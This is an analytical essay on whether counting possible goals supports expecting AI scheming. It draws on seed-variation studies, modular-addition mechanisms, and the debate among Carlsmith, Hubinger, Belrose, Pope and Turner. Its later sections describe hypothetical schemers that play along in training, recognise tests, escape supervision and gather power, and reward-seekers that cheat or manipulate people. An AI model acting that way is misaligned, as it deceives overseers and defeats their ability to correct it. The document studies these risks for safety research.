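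To find the activations for each feature, the researchers show the networks still images in which some squares are red and others have stars, without letting the agents play. They then return to ordinary training levels and add the activations for "red" to an empty square, and separately those for "star". For agent *i*, they calculate

*D*ᵢ = P(box goes to the square edited to be red) − P(box goes to the square edited to have a star).

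They predict that the agent will choose red squares over starred ones if *D*ᵢ is clearly positive, and starred over red if it is clearly negative. They register these predictions before the agents play levels where the two features appear on different squares.

If the agents split evenly between red and starred squares, someone guessing at random would get at least 65 of 100 right only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers should also predict behaviour that is harder to explain by simple attraction, such as whether an agent will take a long detour to reach its preferred square. They should compare their predictions with those from similarity measures or small differences in training performance, to test whether the causal analysis adds anything.

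The method needs testing first. Ding and colleagues propose evaluating interpretability tools on collections of models that differ in behaviour. The researchers could train some extra agents with reward only for red squares and others with reward only for starred ones. If *D*ᵢ doesn't differ between these two groups, finding no difference in it between the 100 seeds would be little evidence that the seeds share a goal. The researchers should also repeat the analysis with several probe seeds for each agent.

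If *D*ᵢ varied between seeds and predicted both their choices and their detours, this would be good evidence that they plan towards different targets. If *D*ᵢ was similar across seeds but their choices differed, the cause might be a difference in perception or ability, or a mechanism that the edits missed. If neither *D*ᵢ nor the choices varied, the seed would seem to make little difference to the goal in this game.

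The design is harder to use with language models, because nobody has a short list of their possible goals. Researchers could instead give models trained from different seeds to separate teams of auditors. Each team would register a description of its model's objective and predict the model's behaviour in new situations. Some teams should get the same model without knowing it. If teams with the same model disagreed as much as teams with different models, the audits would provide no evidence that the seeds had different goals.

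## If models behave alike in training but work differently inside, does that support counting

Steps 5 and 6 of the inference go from differences in goals between seeds to a substantial probability of scheming. The experiments so far provide little evidence of the differences that step 5 requires. A shortcut seems to avoid this problem. Networks that give the same answers often compute them in different ways, so training evidently leaves much of what happens inside a network undetermined. Goals are also inside the network, so perhaps training leaves them undetermined too, and we should expect whichever kind of goal is most numerous.

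### One sum, several algorithms

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping round at 59. About a third of the one-layer networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, and most of these seemed to use one of two algorithms. The "Clock" adds the angles of the two points and reads off the number at the resulting angle. The "Pizza" averages their positions and works out which slice of the circle the result lies in. Networks of both kinds got every sum held out of training right. Which algorithm a network learned depended mainly on its width and on how much the researchers let it use attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each input gets.

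There are only 3,481 possible sums, so two networks that have learned them all give the same answer to every one. The difference between their algorithms appears only when researchers damage the networks. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the representation of the numbers to three circles, a Clock network still got every sum right, but a Pizza network got only 91.4% right. The Pizza algorithm is less reliable for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, because their average lies near the centre, where all the slices meet.

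McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue instead that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the only number in all the sets. The Chinese Remainder Theorem justifies a similar procedure with remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently.

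In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Clock and one as a Pizza. In both, a group of first-layer neurons arranged the sums on the same kind of disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

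A finer description gives a much larger number of mechanisms. Networks can place the numbers round a circle in different orders, for example by stepping 3 places each time, or 17. With 59 numbers there are 29 such orders, and a network usually combines several. If it uses three, there are 3,654 possible combinations. So we could count one mechanism across these networks, two, or several thousand, depending on how finely we describe them.

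### What is there to count?

Someone who says that there are "more" schemers has to be counting something. There are at least four candidates:

| What one counts | Two robots count as the same if | A difference that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter settings | All their weights are equal | One is a copy of the other with two units swapped |
| Mechanisms | They compute their moves in the same way, at some chosen level of detail | One plans forwards from the parcel, the other backwards from the bay |
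| Input-output functions | They would make the same move in every possible situation | One hesitates at glass doors |
| Goals | They aim at the same outcome | One aims for the bay, the other for the charging point |

We can infer little about the numbers in the other rows from a large number in one row. For example, reordering the units in a layer of 128 gives about 4 × 10²¹⁵ parameter settings that all compute the same function. Weights also vary continuously, so "counting" them means comparing volumes, which depend on how we measure them.

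Goals are especially hard to relate to the other three. Two robots with the same goal can have different input-output functions because one is better at finding its way. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a single function also fits many goals. Ngo and colleagues define a goal as an outcome that a system represents and plans towards. Under that definition, two robots could make the same move in every situation and still have different goals.

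The counting argument is about goals, while seed studies mostly observe behaviour in a limited set of situations, and a few observe mechanisms. Training adjusts parameter settings. Inferring variety in one of these four from variety in another requires a reason to think that they vary together.

### What does training leave open?

There is a reasonable argument that it does. Gradient descent changes a network according to the loss, which depends only on the network's outputs. If two mechanisms produce the same outputs on all the training data, they have the same loss. This would be true of a perfect schemer and a perfect saint. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are a harmless example of a difference that doesn't affect the loss, and a harmful goal could be another.

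This argument shows that the loss doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. But the result of training also depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the step size, and these can determine the mechanism when the loss doesn't. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, both the Clock and the Pizza algorithms reached perfect accuracy, but the Clock dominated when networks could use more than a certain amount of attention and the Pizza dominated below it, with a sharp change between the two. Someone who had trained 100 seeds well to one side of that boundary might have found the same algorithm nearly every time. Training might also produce the same goals nearly every time, good or bad, even when the loss doesn't determine them.

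Different mechanisms also don't imply different goals, because many mechanisms can serve the same goal. Fifty robots could each find a route to the bay in a different way and still all have the goal of reaching it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that five Sokoban agents built their plans in much the same way, but even if each agent had planned differently, all five would still have been pushing boxes onto targets.

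Seeing the same few results across different seeds is evidence that training has a strong bias. An astronomically large number of functions fit a typical training set. If SGD drew evenly from all of them, two seeds would almost never agree on new inputs except by chance. But the BERT copies agreed on most new sentence pairs and fell into two clusters. This is hard to reconcile with the strict counting argument, at least if it counts functions.

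A strong bias can favour bad solutions. Most of the BERT copies learned shortcuts that give wrong answers on HANS. Models in the same cluster can also differ in ways that nobody has tested for. For example, maze agents that mostly made the same choice about a red line made different choices about a green one.

### Forty mechanisms

Suppose engineers have catalogued 40 mechanisms that would each give a delivery robot a perfect score in training. When somebody moves the delivery bay, 38 of these mechanisms make the robot take its parcels to the new bay (behaviour A), and the other two make it take them to the charging point (behaviour B). How likely is the next robot to do A?

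- With equal weights on the mechanisms, the answer is 38/40, or 95%.
- With equal weights on the behaviours, it is 50%.
- If the engineers train 100 robots from different seeds and 70 of them do A, the best estimate is about 70%.

The 95% and the 50% come from the same catalogue and the same ignorance about training. The 95% also depends on how finely the engineers divide the mechanisms. If they look more closely at the two B mechanisms and split each into 19 variants, each side has 38 entries, and equal weights on the entries give 50%, even though the robots haven't changed. The 70% stays the same however the engineers divide the mechanisms.

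The 100 seeds are strong evidence against both counts. If the true chance of A were 95%, 70 or fewer A results would occur less than once in 10¹⁵ such studies. If it were 50%, 70 or more would occur about once in 25,000. The true chance is probably between 60% and 78%. The 38 A mechanisms account for 70% of the runs, or about 1.8% each, and the two B mechanisms account for 30%, or 15% each. On average, training is about eight times as likely to produce a particular B mechanism as a particular A mechanism, which the catalogue alone can't show.

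The 30 robots that do B are good evidence for something like step 5, since training evidently doesn't settle whether a robot does A or B. But the same 100 runs create a problem for the move to step 6, which uses the number of possibilities to say which outcome is likely. The runs show that this number is a bad predictor, and we don't need it once we know how often each outcome occurs.

We don't know how often training produces schemers. A laboratory could train 100 capable models, but it might not be able to tell which of them were schemers. This is why people rely on counting instead, even though scheming is where they are least able to check it.

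### When is variety evidence?

Let *O* be the hypothesis that training leaves a model's goal open, so that seeds end up with different goals, and *F* the hypothesis that training fixes the goal, so that every seed gets the same one. Let *V* be the observation that the seeds have different mechanisms. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*O* | *V*) / P(*F* | *V*) = [P(*V* | *O*) / P(*V* | *F*)] × [P(*O*) / P(*F*)].

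The term in the first pair of square brackets is the likelihood ratio. If different mechanisms are equally likely under both hypotheses, this ratio is 1, and observing them is not evidence for either hypothesis over the other.

The ratio is slightly above 1 under Ngo and colleagues' definition, which makes a goal part of the mechanism. Seeds with different goals must therefore have different mechanisms, so P(*V* | *O*) = 1. But seeds with the same goal will usually have different mechanisms too, if one looks closely enough. If P(*V* | *F*) is 0.95, for example, the ratio is about 1.05, and someone who began with even odds should now put the probability of *O* at 51%.

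The ratio would be higher if the researchers described mechanisms more coarsely, for example by recording only whether an agent plans at all. We might expect seeds with the same goal to be alike in this, so a difference would be more surprising under *F* and better evidence for *O*. But it could still be a difference in ability.

Behaviour can be much better evidence. Suppose some robots make long detours to reach the bay and others make equally long detours to reach the charging point. If we would expect to see this half the time on *O* but only 5% of the time on *F*, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises a 50% probability of *O* to about 91%. If every seed instead had the same mechanism, including the part that represents its target, that would favour *F* so strongly that *O* would be almost impossible to defend.

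None of this establishes step 6. Even if chance determines which goal a seed acquires, we still need to know which goals are possible. In the maze experiments, the seeds seem to have differed mainly in which of two ways they detected the same line. That doesn't make it more likely that a plan to gain power was among the other possible outcomes.

### The dispute over indifference

Belrose and Pope attack the inference from "more" to "more likely" with a parody. A network that generalizes has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that has only memorised its training data can do anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" memorisers, and by this reasoning we should expect SGD to produce one, but in practice networks generalize. Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible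 answers, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost none of these functions get even half of the remaining sums right.

Belrose and Pope reject one possible explanation, that networks can't represent the bad functions. They cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fail on held-out examples. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new data. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

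Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Assigning equal probabilities to the six faces of a die gives the right answer, but assigning them to every orientation of the die in space implies that it will sometimes come to rest on a corner. They say the hazy version of the counting argument has the same fault.

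Carlsmith accepts that similar reasoning would once have led people to give memorisation substantial weight, but he thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had evidence about SGD. He returns to the example of Bob, whose city has many more Chinese restaurants than Mexican ones. Suppose the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob spent last weekend playing golf. Bob clearly doesn't choose his leisure activities by how many venues the city has for each, but Carlsmith doubts this should much change our guess about where he had dinner.

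Carlsmith says the parody counts against scheming only if someone can identify a bias in SGD that both explains why networks generalize and disfavours schemers. It isn't clear that a bias towards models that behave similarly in training and afterwards would rule out schemers, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both situations. A bias towards simplicity might even favour schemers, since their goals can be very simple.

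Carlsmith has a point that one failed count doesn't show that a different conclusion is false. But counting failed badly in a case where researchers could check the answer, which is a reason to trust it less where they can't. If Bob had ignored the numbers in every choice we knew about, we would stop giving them much weight when guessing where he ate.

Carlsmith doesn't treat the count as decisive. In the conclusion of his report, he imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. A training run can contain millions of updates, and selection over them could overcome even this ratio. If each update ruled out half of the remaining schemer-like goals and no non-schemer goals, 100 updates would make the odds even, and ten more would make a non-schemer about a thousand times more likely than a schemer.

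For this to work, the updates have to distinguish schemers from non-schemers, and reward can't separate them if both score perfectly. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out whether to play along and watching for chances to escape, which might make it perform slightly worse. For Carlsmith, a key question is how strongly SGD selects against this extra reasoning. He is more worried if training is path dependent, because SGD might then reach a schemer-like goal early and get stuck there, even if a non-schemer would score better. If seed studies show that early differences persist through long training, as Juneja and colleagues found in some fine-tuned BERT models, we have less reason to expect training to remove a goal that arose early by chance.

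Hubinger agrees with Belrose and Pope that counting functions predicts memorisation, but he thinks that functions are the wrong thing to count. In his view, a sound argument has to count algorithms or parameter settings, weighted by a prior close to that of deep learning. He says that his own counting arguments were always of this kind. This answers the parody, because a function that generalises could correspond to a far larger share of the parameter settings than one that memorises. However, Hubinger says that we don't yet understand the parameter space of neural networks well enough to carry out the count effectively, and he is more optimistic about settling the matter by experiment.

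Belrose replies that counting parameter settings instead of functions makes the argument weaker. He can see why someone might think that more functions are schemers, but he finds it far from obvious that more parameter settings lead to scheming, and says this could easily be false. Belrose also denies that a proper calculation would be a counting argument, because it would use the actual distribution of initial weights instead of assuming that all possibilities are equally likely. For very wide networks, theorists can describe the functions that this distribution produces. Hubinger welcomes that approach but points out that it is hard to connect such low-level mathematics to a property like deception.

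Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the counting argument provides approximately no evidence of scheming. To repair it, he says, someone would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to scheming, allowing for the many ways a network can implement the same function. He doubts that Hubinger's arguments could have been about parameter settings if nobody understands parameter space well enough to make such arguments. Turner's conclusion covers only models that developers pretrain and then fine-tune with human feedback. He explicitly excludes systems trained to act autonomously, and such training has since become much more common.

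Turner also mentions evidence that the volume a function takes up in parameter space is a good guide to how likely SGD is to find it. If that is right, training many seeds is a way to estimate relative volumes without a theory of parameter space. This works only for properties we can detect in the finished models, and the dispute is mostly about a property that nobody can yet detect reliably.

### Are goals things one can count?

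Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI's goals are separate items that can each be assigned a probability. Treating them this way would make more sense if a model had something like a slot for its goal and a general-purpose engine that pursued whatever was in the slot. They expect trained networks to be collections of heuristics instead, with "goal" as a label that observers apply to some of the resulting behaviour.

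Belrose and Pope borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which look to it like small black dots. If nearly all the small black dots in its environment are flies, evolution can't favour frogs that want flies over frogs that want dots. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about which the frog wants. If so, someone who lists "flies" and "dots" as two goals is counting two descriptions of the same frog.

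Carlsmith replies that some goals are more than labels. When a person books a flight to New York because they want to be there, they represent being in New York and how the flight will get them there, and this helps explain why they book it. But he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weak sense.

The disagreement is partly empirical. The Sokoban agents show that training can produce a network that represents a plan and acts on it, even when nobody designed it to plan, so some behaviour that looks goal-directed is more than a loose set of reflexes. But a network that plans does not necessarily have a slot for its goal. To show that it does, researchers would have to replace an agent's target with a very different one and find that the agent pursues the new target just as competently. The experiments with the maze and Sokoban agents showed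 much less than this, since they changed only where the agents went and which routes they took.

### Different motives, same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) approach the problem through causes instead of numbers. They consider "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's thinking that drive its actions, and ask which patterns lead to actions in training that help those same patterns survive into the deployed model. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds that would do well:

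- Fitness-seekers aim for influence in deployment for its own sake, or for something closely connected to being selected, such as reward.
- Schemers aim for influence in deployment because it will give them power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- Kludges aim for a mixture of things that led to selection in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes the particular tests.

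If all three are as good as they can be at getting selected, they behave alike in training. For example, they would all cheat on a task whenever that increased their reward. But they could behave very differently later. As a fitness-seeker became more capable, it might find new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. A kludge that had learned to cheat on programming tests probably wouldn't try a strategy unlike anything in its training.

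This improves on a bare count because it rules out patterns that would not have caused their own selection, however numerous they are. But it doesn't favor any of the three remaining kinds over the others. To choose between them, we need to know which SGD finds more easily. Hubinger, Carlsmith and their critics also arrive at this question about inductive bias.

The claim that the three behave alike assumes that one way of behaving does best in training. If several did equally well, models with different motives might already behave differently before deployment, and so might two models with the same motive.

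The follow-up also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which it says may be the dominant cause of an AI's motivations. It expects motivations to change during deployment too, as AIs gain better memory and communicate more with each other. Such changes after training would limit what a seed study could show, even if researchers could read goals directly. Reflection might make the motives of two seeds converge or diverge, whether or not they matched at the end of training.

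### What would a population of schemers look like?

Suppose a laboratory trains 100 highly capable robots from different seeds. The table compares four possible results. A "recognisable" test is one that a schemer would identify as a test.

| The 100 robots | In training | On recognisable tests | When they believe nobody can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All want only to deliver parcels | Alike | Alike | Alike |
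| Kludges that learned different proxies | Alike | Different | Different |
| Schemers that all have the same final goal | Alike | Alike | Alike |
| Schemers with 100 different final goals | Alike | Alike | Alike while they gather power, then different |

The schemers with 100 different goals have the variety of goals that step 5 describes, but the tests don't reveal it. Every robot delivers its parcels because it wants the laboratory to trust it. The robots might even act alike for some time after escaping supervision, since money, computers and freedom from oversight are useful for almost any goal. We would therefore expect perfect agreement on these tests whether the robots only want to deliver parcels or all want something else.

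Disagreement can even be mildly reassuring. Suppose 100 schemers would agree on all the tests with probability 0.9, and 100 non-schemers with probability 0.6, because some would have learned different proxies. If the laboratory initially thought the robots were 25% likely to be schemers, agreement would raise that probability to 33%, and disagreement would lower it to about 8%. These numbers are invented, and other plausible ones would reverse the result. For example, non-schemers that had all learned the intended goal might agree more reliably than schemers, who could differ in how well they recognise tests or how much risk they accept.

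Existing seed studies of this kind provide little evidence about scheming, whether the seeds agree or disagree. A BERT classifier or a maze agent can't scheme, because it doesn't know that it is in training. Disagreement between such models is evidence about inductive bias, and extending it to models that understand their situation would require a further argument.

A mixed population is even harder to identify. If three of the 100 robots were schemers and the rest wanted to deliver parcels, all 100 would behave alike on tests they could recognise as tests. Even if a perfect test found no schemers among 100 seeds, the true rate could still be about 3%.

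Changing the seed also shows only the outcomes that one training procedure makes likely. If a procedure leads to some goal once in 10¹⁵ runs, no feasible seed study will find it. But picking out one possibility in 10¹⁵ takes only about 50 yes-or-no choices, and a small deliberate change to the procedure, such as a different first stage of training, might settle enough of them to make the rare outcome the usual one. Successive models from the same laboratory typically differ by much more than that.
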